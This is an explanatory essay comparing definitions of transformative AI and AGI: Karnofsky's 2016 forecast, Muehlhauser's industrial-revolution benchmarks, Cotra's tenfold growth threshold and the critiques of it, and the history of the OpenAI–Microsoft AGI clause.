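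Some of Karnofsky's evidence came from a 2014 survey of leading AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 10% chance of existing, respondents gave a median answer of 2024 and a mean of 2034. Karnofsky considered this mostly a harder target than transformative AI, so the survey seemed to support at least a 10% chance of transformative AI. But he had little faith in the survey, because he thought the respondents had answered without much thought and that people who agree to answer such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about the technology.

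He relied more on long discussions with three friends who were then early in their research careers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. (Amodei now heads the AI company Anthropic.) With three other researchers, they listed the kinds of human reasoning that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. The list did not seem especially long, and it seemed that many of the problems on it might have overlapping solutions. Together, the researchers' estimates suggested a chance of 10% or more.

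Karnofsky acknowledged that this was weak public evidence. His view rested on many undocumented conversations, and he did not expect the post to convince outsiders. But he argued that 10% reflected more than a reluctance to say "never". For comparison, he would have given a 5% chance or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years.

Nearly all of this evidence concerned broadly capable machines. The survey covered systems that could carry out most professions, and the list of unsolved problems mattered because solving a few of them might produce AI that matched people in many domains. Karnofsky gave no separate estimate for narrow systems, even though he said the variety of paths was important to his view. The 10% estimate could therefore have applied almost as well to AGI.

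### Would AGI be transformative?

Karnofsky thought AGI would probably be transformative because it would likely meet the condition about jobs and wages, and a system that met that condition would likely, "though not definitely", satisfy definition #1. He gave no probabilities, but if each of these steps had, for example, an 80% chance of holding, AGI would have at least a 64% chance of being transformative, since it could also transform the world through science or weapons without meeting the condition about jobs.

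In a footnote, Karnofsky noted that AGI could fail definition #2 by costing much more than human workers. He called this a fairly minor discrepancy because computing tends to get cheaper quickly. If an AGI at first cost ten times as much as the people it could replace, and its cost then halved every two years, it would match their wages after six or seven years. A funder planning for decades can ignore that delay, but it would be a large error in a timeline given to the nearest year. Open Philanthropy's own definition of AGI, written in 2023, included a condition about cost.

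Karnofsky did not mention that his definition of AGI covers only intellectual tasks, while many full-time jobs involve lifting, driving, cleaning or building. An AGI without a capable robot body might be unable to do most of the world's jobs. It could still qualify as transformative if intellectual work accounted for over half of all wages, and it might help engineers design better robots, but neither follows from the definition of AGI.

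The least certain step is inferring a system's effects on the world from its capabilities, because a machine changes little if nobody uses it. Karnofsky's claim is strongest for an AGI that is cheap, able to do physical work or direct machines that can, and free of legal limits on its use. The less a real system fits that description, the less its effects can be inferred from its generality.

### Four cases

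The differences are easiest to see in examples. In these examples, AGI has the meaning Karnofsky took from Wikipedia. The first two systems can do over half of the world's paid work and cost no more than human workers.

| System | AGI? | Definition #1? | Definition #2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that businesses and laboratories use everywhere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same AGI under a worldwide ban | Yes | No | Yes |
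| Narrow AI that invents something as important as the steam engine | No | Yes | Only if it could do all the scientists' work |
| Self-driving cars | No | No | No |

People who assume that AGI and transformative AI are the same thing usually have in mind an AGI that transforms society. Coefficient Giving's June 2026 *Request for Proposals* for work on global health describes a version of this case in which AI automates research and a substantial share of labour, growth becomes explosive, and rapidly eliminating global poverty may become technically possible. Even then, the two might not arrive at the same time. The funder expects AI to speed up reading the literature and designing molecules far more than laboratory work, clinical trials, regulatory review or manufacturing, so patients might still wait years for a drug that an AGI designed in an afternoon.

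People might build AGI but barely use it, for example because governments ban it. A commenter on Ajeya Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* points to precedents: nuclear power, human cloning and the genetic engineering of people could also have changed life greatly, but governments regulate all of them tightly. The commenter argues that to transform society, AI would probably have to take over much of management and make decisions without human approval, and that voters and officials may try to stop this. Chip factories would be an obvious place for governments to intervene, because they cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide.

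Another commenter replies that people will not take the danger seriously until AGI exists, which will be too late. In this commenter's view, governments have restrained only technologies that frightened everyone, as nuclear reactors did, or that were not yet well developed. Governments would also want AGI for themselves, as they wanted nuclear weapons.

Neither commenter shows that a lasting ban is likely or impossible, but the example does not depend on how likely one is. As long as the ban held, the world would contain AGI but no transformative AI in the sense of definition #1. If the ban ended after 30 years, the same machine could become transformative without being improved. Even rarely used AGI could have a large effect. A government that ran its AGI for a single month to design a weapon that settled a war might transform the world while almost nobody else had access to the system.

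Under looser definitions of AGI, systems that are AGI but not transformative already exist. According to *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI, and superintelligence?*, some people have applied the term AGI to Gato, a single DeepMind model that could do many different tasks. Gato had no effect comparable to an industrial revolution.

Karnofsky thought narrow AI could be transformative. Besides the AI that designs experiments, he imagined systems that would accelerate a few highly important areas of science but be limited elsewhere. He also imagined that AI could greatly expand surveillance by doing most of the work of interpreting large amounts of data. Whether that counted as transformative, he wrote, would depend on how it played out. A camera network that let a government detect and crush every future opposition movement might qualify, because it could make a society's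 political order permanent, while one that helped the police solve more burglaries would fall far short.

Karnofsky listed developments that he considered important although they might never be transformative, including self-driving cars, better surveillance and automation with major economic effects. Open Philanthropy was interested in these too, but he wrote that, if his views were right, most of the importance of the cause came from the possibility of transformative AI. He therefore also used the term to exclude lesser developments, which required readers to understand how large a change he meant.

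### How large a change

In *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reported that most people who came across the organization's definition misunderstood it. He blamed the popular idea that AI and other technologies are about to bring a "fourth industrial revolution". The phrase sounds similar, but the people who use it count electrification, computers and the like as the second and third revolutions, and expect AI to be the next. They generally mean a much smaller change than Open Philanthropy, which meant one as large as the original Industrial Revolution.

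To show the difference, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human welfare and power over recorded history. He had compiled them for *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a personal report from 2017 that did not represent the funder's position:

- life expectancy at birth
- economic output per person
- the percentage of people living in extreme poverty
- the energy people capture per person per day, as food, fuel and raw materials
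- the capacity to make war
- the percentage of people living in a democracy

Muehlhauser included war-making capacity alongside measures of human welfare as a proxy for technology in general, because historians and archaeologists have unusually good records of weapons and armies, and a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods.

All six measures changed far more after about 1800 than at any earlier time on record. Average life expectancy varied by perhaps five years before industrialisation, then rose to about 36 years above its earlier peak by 2000. Output per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about $90 and $200 from ancient times to 1800, then rose to $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. On a chart of the whole period, the changes during the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars look small by comparison. Muehlhauser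 left out the agricultural revolution, Karnofsky's other benchmark, because most of it happened before recorded history, so there are no comparable figures for it.

The numbers are rougher than they look on the chart. Historians have only estimates for most of the period, and Muehlhauser drew slowly rising lines for life expectancy and poverty in the centuries before good records. The figures for energy and war cover only the leading regions of East and West. He found no usable long-run data on happiness or the quality of social life. He also assumed that the industrial revolution caused the improvements, which he admitted was "quite plausibly wrong". These problems matter little for his purpose, because even if the estimates of output before 1800 were wrong by a factor of three, the later rise would still be far larger than any earlier fluctuation.

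The chart also clarifies some harder cases. In his 2017 report, Muehlhauser guessed that a universal cure for cancer would have a vastly smaller impact than AI that could automate most human labour. A narrow AI that cured every cancer and did nothing else would therefore be important but not transformative, like self-driving cars. One of Karnofsky's examples of transformative AI is a system that speeds up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. But Muehlhauser lists the Scientific Revolution among the events that changed human welfare and power much less than industrialisation, so such an AI would count only if its discoveries led to larger practical changes.

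A transition of this size could also be a disaster, since neither definition requires people to benefit. In *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, a summary of the same research, Muehlhauser guessed that knocking civilisation off its upward path would take the deaths of perhaps 15% or more of the world's population. The Black Death and the conquests of Genghis Khan each killed about 10%, and neither seems to have come close to starting a lasting decline. If he is right, an AI accident that killed 100 million people would not be transformative, even though it would be among the worst events in history.

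Muehlhauser set no threshold on any of the six measures. Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, later adopted one for the economy, saying in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that she meant growth ten times faster. Without a threshold, the term is easy to apply too broadly. Coefficient Giving's 2026 request for proposals does not define "transformative AI", and its examples of such a future range from explosive growth to a world in which poor countries lose call-centre and software work to machines. Losing that work could greatly harm those countries, but by itself it would be closer to the "fourth industrial revolution" that Muehlhauser was trying to exclude.

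He also explained that the forecast of at least 10% by 2036 did not necessarily mean the full effects would be visible by then. Open Philanthropy thought there was a decent chance that developments in AI over the next few decades would more or less "lock in" an impact on that scale, though the impact itself might take much longer to unfold. Muehlhauser compared this to the situation in 1810, when the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may already have been practically guaranteed. Output per person worldwide was then still close to what it had been for most of recorded history, so even perfect economic statistics for that year would have shown little sign of the change.

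## How transformation is measured, and objections to defining AI by its effects

Muehlhauser's charts showed how large a change Open Philanthropy had in mind, but people still had to judge whether a later change was comparable. The industrial revolution is hard to use as a measure because the growth it started has continued since, and output per person rose far more in the twentieth century than in the age of steam.

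Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone tried to make the comparison more precise by sorting technologies by the kind of change they caused. Cotra used a rate of economic growth instead.

### Three grades of transformation

In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four earlier definitions and thought them too broad for forecasting. Allan Dafoe's 2018 definition referred to AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", but "radical" is as unclear as "transformative". Karnofsky's definition and a 2019 one by Zhang and Dafoe avoided this circularity by using historical comparisons, but it was still far from obvious how AI would cause a comparable change. Gruetzemacher's earlier definition set a minimum, the replacement of people in 50% of economically useful work, but it was unclear how to treat new kinds of work that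 AI might create.

Their own proposal begins with whether society could undo the change. They call a technology transformative if it has the potential to cause "practically irreversible change" in some important part of life. Irreversibility alone would let in too much. The QWERTY keyboard dates from 1878 and is almost impossible to displace, although many people consider it a poor arrangement of keys. They therefore also consider how broad a change is and how extreme it is, meaning how large it is for the time it takes. In a later version of the paper, this gives three grades:

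| Grade | Extent of the change | Historical examples | AI that might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain | Nuclear weapons in warfare | Drone swarms, mass surveillance |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Widely used language interfaces, automated decision-making |
| Radically transformative | Equally broad, and extreme enough to radically change measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that do most economically relevant tasks or automate much of science |

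The middle grade corresponds to what economists call general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy, prompt further inventions and raise productivity. Electricity changed almost every part of life, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do not think it changed long-run measures of human welfare as sharply as the industrial revolution did.

The boundaries between grades depend on judgement. The 2019 version had only two main grades and listed nuclear power beside electricity. The later version put nuclear weapons in a grade of their own, because their effects were largely confined to a few domains. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept that AI surveillance might belong in a higher grade if it made authoritarian governments very hard to remove.

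"The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence" uses "radically transformative" for what Open Philanthropy calls transformative AI, and "transformative" for AI with effects on the scale of electricity. A forecast that "transformative AI" will arrive by some date could therefore come true in the paper's sense decades before it came true in Open Philanthropy's.

### Growth ten times faster

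Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy estimated when a developer could afford to train a transformative model. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, her general definition required many copies of the model to have at least "as profound an impact on the world's trajectory" as the Industrial Revolution. She also gave a measurable version, in which software counts as transformative if it would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, assuming people used it wherever that was profitable.

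The threshold varies slightly between sources. On AXRP, Cotra described an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25, or about 32% growth a year instead of 2.8%. Her colleague Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives Cotra's threshold as roughly 20–30% a year.

An economy that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, and after n years it is (1 + g)^n times its original size.

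| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 34 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 times | 26 times |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 times | 490 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 times | 7,500 times |

The last column covers roughly one generation. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, points out that with 20% annual growth, children would grow up to be about 500 times richer than their parents. An economy growing at 3% takes a century to expand 19-fold, while one growing at 30% would take a little over 11 years. After a decade, an economy growing at 30% would be more than twice the size of one growing at 20%.

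Tamay Besiroglu, who studies AI and economic growth, explained the choice of ten on the podcast Hear This Idea (2024). He said the industrial revolution made output grow perhaps ten times faster than in the farming era, or slightly more. Davidson's figures show the same pattern over a longer period. World growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so another tenfold rise would bring it to 30%. The early figures are rough estimates, and two or three such steps are a weak basis for predicting another.

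The threshold also excludes some very large changes. If AI raised world growth from 3% to 6% a year and held it there for a century, the economy would grow about 340-fold instead of 19-fold, but the growth rate would only have doubled. Cotra's definition therefore depends on how suddenly the world changes as well as how much. This suits her purpose. She told AXRP that what mattered to a philanthropist was an intense transition that people might want to anticipate and improve.

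The number has less influence on Cotra's forecast than its prominence suggests. A footnote in Epoch AI's guide says that the forecast depends mostly on her estimates of the computation in human brains and evolution, and that she would probably have used the same estimates with a somewhat different definition. In her 2022 *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she adopted a lower bar for transformative AI, which was one of her main reasons for expecting it sooner.

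In a more recent post on Planned Obsolescence, she defined several milestones by what would happen if people stopped working in a field. AI reaches "adequacy" when it can make any progress there without people. It reaches "parity" when it passes Todd's test, meaning that removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the people. It reaches "supremacy" when removing the people would speed the field up, as in chess, where a human partner only makes a computer play worse. Cotra applies the three milestones to AI research and to everything involved in producing AI, from chip factories to power plants. Because the milestones concern who does the work, AI could reach some of them before growth changed at all.

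### Waiting for the effects

Nobody can confirm that an AI system meets an impact-based definition until its effects appear. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this objection in 2025 in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They argue that such definitions are useless for practical purposes because they give no way to anticipate how a long process of adoption will end. Economic statistics would add to the delay, since a single year of 30% growth might be a recovery from a slump and economists would want to see several such years. A threshold of tenfold growth also does not specify how long the growth must last.

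One reply is to define transformative AI by the effects it could have. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone refer to a technology's "potential" because no one can be certain of its effects in advance. Cotra similarly said on AXRP that a transformative model is one that would double the economy within a couple of years if someone dropped it into the world today. A model could meet this condition, like Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages, on the day its developers finished training it.

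This makes the definition useful earlier but harder to check. Potential growth does not appear in any statistics, so someone has to predict it from tests of the system, and people who disagree about AI's economic effects will make different predictions. Cotra's adequacy milestone has a similar problem. No company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it, so nobody would know when AIs first became able to do it. A funder can act on a rough judgement of the date, but such a judgement could not settle a bet.

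Defining the term by potential effects also reduces the problem of slow adoption. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread because businesses had to develop products, train workers and reorganise, while governments had to write new rules. If AI spreads at the same pace, a system that could transform the economy might exist for 30 years before growth reached Cotra's threshold. She excludes much of that delay by assuming that people use the software wherever it is profitable.

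It doesn't remove all of it, because laws and customs partly determine which uses are profitable. For example, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an AI medical researcher could not fully replace a human one unless society let AI run large experiments on people, which they think society should not and will not allow. Someone applying Cotra's definition has to decide whether to assume such rules stay in place, and that decision could change whether a system qualifies.

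AI might also be adopted faster than past technologies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think it could transform society much more quickly than electricity did because so much existing information technology already incorporates it. That is a good reason to expect fast adoption in office software, but a weaker one in construction or medicine, where people also need to change equipment and procedures.

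### Many causes at once

Even if growth accelerated tenfold, it might be hard to tell how much AI had contributed. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has ever caused a change as large as the industrial revolution. Kapoor and Narayanan remark that if steam power had been enough on its own, the Roman Empire would have industrialised. In the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Besiroglu describe the industrial revolution as simultaneous changes in agriculture, transport, law, finance and cities, and they expect very capable AI to be one of many causes of the next acceleration.

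The difficulty is partly mathematical. Suppose growth would be 3% with neither advanced AI nor cheap robots, 8% with either one alone, and 30% with both. When both are present, removing either one would reduce growth by 22 percentage points. If each technology is credited with the growth that would disappear without it, the credits add up to 44 points, although growth rose by only 27. Cotra points out that people and machines on farms complement each other in this way. Without people, harvests would fall to nothing, and without modern machines they would probably fall by well over 90%.

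Someone applying the definition can avoid dividing the credit by asking whether the acceleration would have happened without AI. In the example it would not, because robots alone would leave growth at 8%. The robots would pass the same test, but that doesn't matter if the purpose is only to establish that AI was necessary. Combined with the growth threshold, this test answers most of the objection. The threshold is needed because many inventions were necessary for the modern economy.

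Another answer, from Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, is that AI is arguably an underlying method that produces many technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robot learning. If these technologies together brought about a transition, people could credit AI without deciding which program mattered most. But they would then learn little about any individual system from the term "transformative AI".

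### Disasters that growth figures would miss

AI could also cause a catastrophe before economists recorded any unusual growth. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone warn that a sudden technical breakthrough might have radical effects without smaller ones first to serve as a warning. A disaster also doesn't have to involve unusual growth. A government that used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow could do permanent damage while its economy grew by 1% a year.

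Defining transformative AI by its potential effects covers some of these cases. An AI that could have multiplied economic growth but killed everyone first would still qualify. An AI good only at designing pathogens would not, because no profitable use of it would speed up the world economy tenfold. Karnofsky's original comparison could include that AI if the resulting change were large enough, so the growth threshold is a poor substitute for his comparison when a system is narrow but dangerous. The threshold also cannot be used to identify the point of no return, after which people could no longer prevent a catastrophe.

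Growth in total output does not show who benefits. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024) describes scenarios in which transformative AI emerges within 5 or 20 years, and output rises more than tenfold while wages collapse. Whether people were better off would then depend largely on who owned the machines and how governments shared the income.

### Which systems would count

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked Cotra whether a definition based only on effects was concrete enough to work with, since it doesn't specify what the program looks like or does. She replied that this was partly intentional, because Open Philanthropy wanted to discuss the consequences of AI without first settling whether it would be a single program or many. But she agreed that the definition lacked concreteness, and said that she and her colleagues used more specific pictures when they planned.

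One of those pictures was a "virtual human" that could do what a remote worker does, about as well, quickly and cheaply. Cotra thought this would be enough to transform the economy, though a somewhat less capable model might also be enough. For her forecast, she estimated when someone could afford the computation to train such a model. She noted that transformative AI might come earlier if many specialised models together had the same effect, or later if developers lacked suitable training data.

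Each step makes the forecast easier to calculate but moves it further from the original definition. Someone could accept Cotra's estimate of when a virtual human will be affordable and still doubt that it would make the economy grow by 30% a year. Her reply to Filan shows that the definition can serve its purpose without describing a system, but anyone who wants to test or regulate transformative AI also needs that description.

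### "AGI is not a milestone"

Kapoor and Narayanan use the gap between ability and effect to argue against treating AGI as an important event. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which gave the Manhattan Project a clear goal. Nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded, and its use soon changed the war and world politics. They expect AGI to have no obvious moment of arrival and no immediate effect.

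Their example is an improved version of o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025 and trained to search the web and use other software. Asked to play chess, the improved system could download a chess program and beat any human. It might outperform people at enough tasks to meet some definitions of AGI, but it could not learn lasting skills from experience without further training, and it would probably fail badly at many real-world tasks. They argue that if its maker announced that it was AGI, businesses and regulators would have no new reason to act.

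Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that AGI would cause sudden mass unemployment. When machines make a task cheap, it loses economic value and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. Kapoor and Narayanan consider 10% annual growth possible in the long run but see no clear route to it. The industrial revolution greatly accelerated growth, but they think the internet barely affected GDP. Even during the industrial revolution, annual growth averaged below 3% and was remarkable because it lasted for decades.

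Their case against relying on announcements of AGI is stronger than their case that change will be slow. No agreed test marks the arrival of AGI, and companies have financial reasons to declare it early, so an announcement alone is poor evidence that anything has changed. This would be true even if AI went on to transform the economy within five years. The prediction that AI's effects will take decades is weaker because it is based on earlier technologies, and people had to adapt the economy to all of those.

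### If AI does the research

People who expect much faster growth reply that AI could do that work too. Davidson develops this argument most fully. He suggests that growth sped up for most of history because new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The cycle broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as output rose. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly steady 2% a year.

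AI could restart the cycle if it were able to replace people in both research and production. Higher output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and raise output again. Ordinary machines cannot sustain this cycle because people have to run them. If a factory keeps adding machines but not workers, the workers eventually have as many machines as they can run, and each new one adds very little output. If the machines could also do the workers' jobs, this limit would disappear.

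Cotra thinks the change could be fast. Once AI reaches parity in AI research, she expects the field to have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. She expects AI to reach supremacy in the field within about another year. The resulting systems could learn to operate robots, mines and chip factories from far less data than current systems need. A company would then use AI to remove the obstacles that Kapoor and Narayanan expect to slow it down.

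Kapoor and Narayanan answer that AI already automates a significant part of AI research, and that progress still depends on real-world data, computing power and a willingness to try unpopular ideas. They say that producing new findings is not what holds science back. They also expect the weakest sectors of the economy to limit overall growth. Suppose a product takes ten years to develop, including two years of trials that nobody can shorten. Even if AI did everything else instantly, development would be only five times faster. It could be ten times faster only if the unavoidable steps took no more than one year. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of the work AI could not speed up.

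Neither side has shown that the other is wrong. Davidson concluded that growth above 30% a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years, but output per person has not grown any faster, apparently because new ideas are becoming harder to find. Adding AI systems as researchers might run into the same problem. He also reported a survey in which every expert gave a 90% chance that growth per person would average below 5% a year to 2100. But the survey did not mention advanced AI, and the participants did not consider themselves leading experts on such long forecasts.

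More recent writing has not settled the matter. In October 2025, Harford found the theory of AI-driven explosive growth "plausible enough". Kapoor and Narayanan, also in 2025, conceded that they could be wrong about AI improving itself, and that self-improvement might cause some sudden effects even if wider adoption remained slow. They want early warning systems for it, but they point out that AGI could exist without AI being close to improving itself in this way, and that AI could be close to doing so without AGI. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, argues that AI could revolutionise the world without explosive growth, so he uses "transformative" for a smaller change than Cotra did.

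Cotra's argument is most open to challenge on the step from research to physical production. She describes this step mainly as rolling out AI to enough places and manufacturing enough robotic parts, which is close to the slow process that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. In the later *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate a version of this question, whether AI systems could keep increasing their numbers if every human died. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. They consider the shortcomings of humanoid robots and the importance of tacit knowledge, the skills people have but cannot easily write down. The pace at which human businesses adopt AI will matter much less if machines can acquire those skills and build more machines. Otherwise, even very fast AI research will be held up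 until people build the factories.

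## Definitions by work, and why funders, laboratories and researchers differ

With a work-based definition, an observer could in principle test a machine before economic growth accelerates, by giving it people's jobs and counting how many it can do. Companies and funders have attached money to such definitions, so small differences in wording have had consequences.

### OpenAI's charter

The definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", excludes some useful software. A program that drafts contracts for a lawyer to correct is probably not autonomous enough to count. A program that handles insurance claims as well as the average clerk doesn't outperform humans, even if it costs a hundredth as much and every insurer switches to it. The definition also has no condition about cost, so a system that did most work slightly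 better than people would qualify even if it cost ten times their wages.

"Most" presumably means more than half, but OpenAI doesn't specify half of what. As with Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages, the result can depend on whether someone counts workers or their pay. The definition includes physical work by default, since people pay for plumbing and harvesting. Software without a robot body could still meet the definition if computer work made up more than half the total. The definition excludes unpaid work, so childcare counts as economically valuable when a nanny does it but not when a parent does the same things at home.

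The charter also has no base year, whereas Karnofsky tied his comparison to the jobs of 2016. Under the charter, machines could therefore qualify as AGI when they are released and stop qualifying as customers adopt them and prices fall. Suppose people in an economy earn $100 billion a year and machines learn to do $60 billion of that work better than they can. Competition then drives the price of the automated work down to $6 billion. Machines outperform people at 60% of valuable work at the old prices but only 13% at the new ones, because human work still brings in $40 billion of the $46 billion total.

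OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", and one of the charter's promises depends on that definition. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. A rival might be two years from AGI that works at a computer and ten years from AGI that also repairs roofs, so OpenAI could honour or postpone its promise by choosing how to read "most".

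OpenAI has also used a definition based on ability. Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet this definition by reasoning better than people across many subjects, while still being too slow or unreliable to do most of their jobs.

### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. Under this arrangement, OpenAI would gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, and the charter's wording would have left plenty of room to dispute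 whether AGI had been achieved.

In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial condition for AGI. According to the passage Willison quotes, AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

The phrase "only when" makes $100 billion in profit a necessary condition for AGI, but perhaps not a sufficient one. People often summarise the threshold as OpenAI's definition of AGI, and Willison reads it roughly that way. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, however, describes it as an addition to the requirement that AI outperform people at most commercially valuable work. On that account, a highly profitable chatbot that could do only a few jobs would not have been AGI. Both accounts depend on The Information's reporting,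 since the companies had not published the agreement.

The condition also concerned the ability to generate profits, which left unclear whether OpenAI had to earn the $100 billion first. If it did, AGI could have been many years away under the contract, whatever OpenAI's systems could do, because the company was losing money at the time and, according to The Decoder, did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If the ability was enough, someone had to forecast the profits. The quoted passage also gives no period over which the profits would be counted. A product that made $5 billion a year would reach the total in 20 years, and ordinary software companies have done as well as that.

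The condition makes little sense as a measure of machine intelligence, but it is easier to understand as protection for investors. Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI had systems valuable enough to pay early investors everything they could claim.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed the procedure for declaring AGI on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration, but did not specify who would choose the experts or what they would look for. In February 2026, the two companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed.

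Two months later, the two companies amended their agreement, removing most of the reasons to care about its AGI clause. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and notes that The Verge came to the same conclusion. The announcement does not mention AGI, which supports the inference without quite proving it.

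| Term of the agreement | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Selling access to OpenAI's models through cloud services | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with some exceptions | On any provider's cloud |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
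| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

Over seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft tied terms of their contract to the word "AGI", then to a sum of money, then to the judgement of a panel, and finally to fixed dates such as 2030, which leave no room for dispute about whether they have arrived. OpenAI gave "greater predictability" as a benefit of the new terms. It is very hard to predict when a contract that ends with the arrival of AGI will expire.

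### The 2023 essay contest

Open Philanthropy needed a definition for a different purpose when it offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its staff's minds about AI. The contest followed a larger one that the Future Fund, another philanthropic funder, had started in 2022 and abandoned when the fund collapsed. Entrants could address either the probability of AGI by 1 January 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI system, assuming someone developed AGI by 2070.

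In a footnote to *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) defined AGI as something like AI that people can "quickly and affordably" train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They called AGI "a notoriously thorny concept to define precisely" and said they were really interested in the potential existential threat from advanced AI. They also welcomed essays about transformative AI, human-level AI or PASTA, Karnofsky's name for AI that automates scientific and technological progress.

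This definition also emphasizes work, but it differs from OpenAI's in almost every part. "Nearly all" is a much higher bar than "most". Meeting it would require robots or something equivalent, because physical tasks are too large a part of the economy to ignore. But a machine only has to do the tasks, not do them better than people.

The training condition makes the definition partly about a model's ability to learn. A model that had never seen a tax return would qualify if its developers could teach it accountancy in a week for a modest sum. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to test what a company has built and estimate what it could cheaply build.

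The phrase "strategically valuable" best reflects a worry about catastrophe. Military planners, diplomats and intelligence analysts earn a tiny share of the world's wages, so a definition based on pay could leave out their work. An AI that did everything except plan wars and persuade governments might meet OpenAI's definition yet pose a smaller threat than one that did only those two things.

The table applies these definitions to four imaginary systems. It lists the reported $100 billion threshold as a separate condition because a system could meet it without meeting either definition.

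| System | OpenAI's charter | 2023 contest | Could generate $100 billion in profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap software that beats people at all computer work, which makes up 60% of wages | Yes | No | Probably |
| Software and robots that beat people at nearly all work, at ten times the cost | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Software and robots that do nearly all work as well as people, at the same cost | No | Yes | Probably |
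| One very popular program that does a single job | No | No | Possibly |

No two columns agree throughout. The third system is especially hard to classify under the charter, because machines that could do nearly everything for the same money as people would make the economy very different from today's, but would not outperform anyone. OpenAI would probably want to count this system as AGI, and could do so by interpreting "outperform" to include working at night or without holidays.

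Even judges who shared the contest's definition gave very different forecasts. Open Philanthropy (2023) reported that their probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Their probabilities of an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Multiplying a judge's two probabilities would not give that judge's overall estimate of the risk, because the questions have different deadlines.

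### What each group needs the term for

The simplest explanation for all these definitions is that people want them for different things.

A funder choosing among causes has to compare the size of their effects. It can leave open what kind of machine would have a large effect, as Karnofsky did in 2016 to avoid overlooking narrow systems. A vague threshold is tolerable for this purpose, because a cause can deserve money even if the change it might bring is only half as large as the industrial revolution.

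A laboratory needs a goal that can attract employees and investors for many years. The phrase "most economically valuable work" suits a company that hopes to sell that work, and it implies an enormous market, though the charter does not mention one. For a contract, the laboratory needs a definition that lets two parties with opposing interests agree that AGI has been achieved. The charter's definition was never well suited to this, which is presumably why the companies kept supplementing it.

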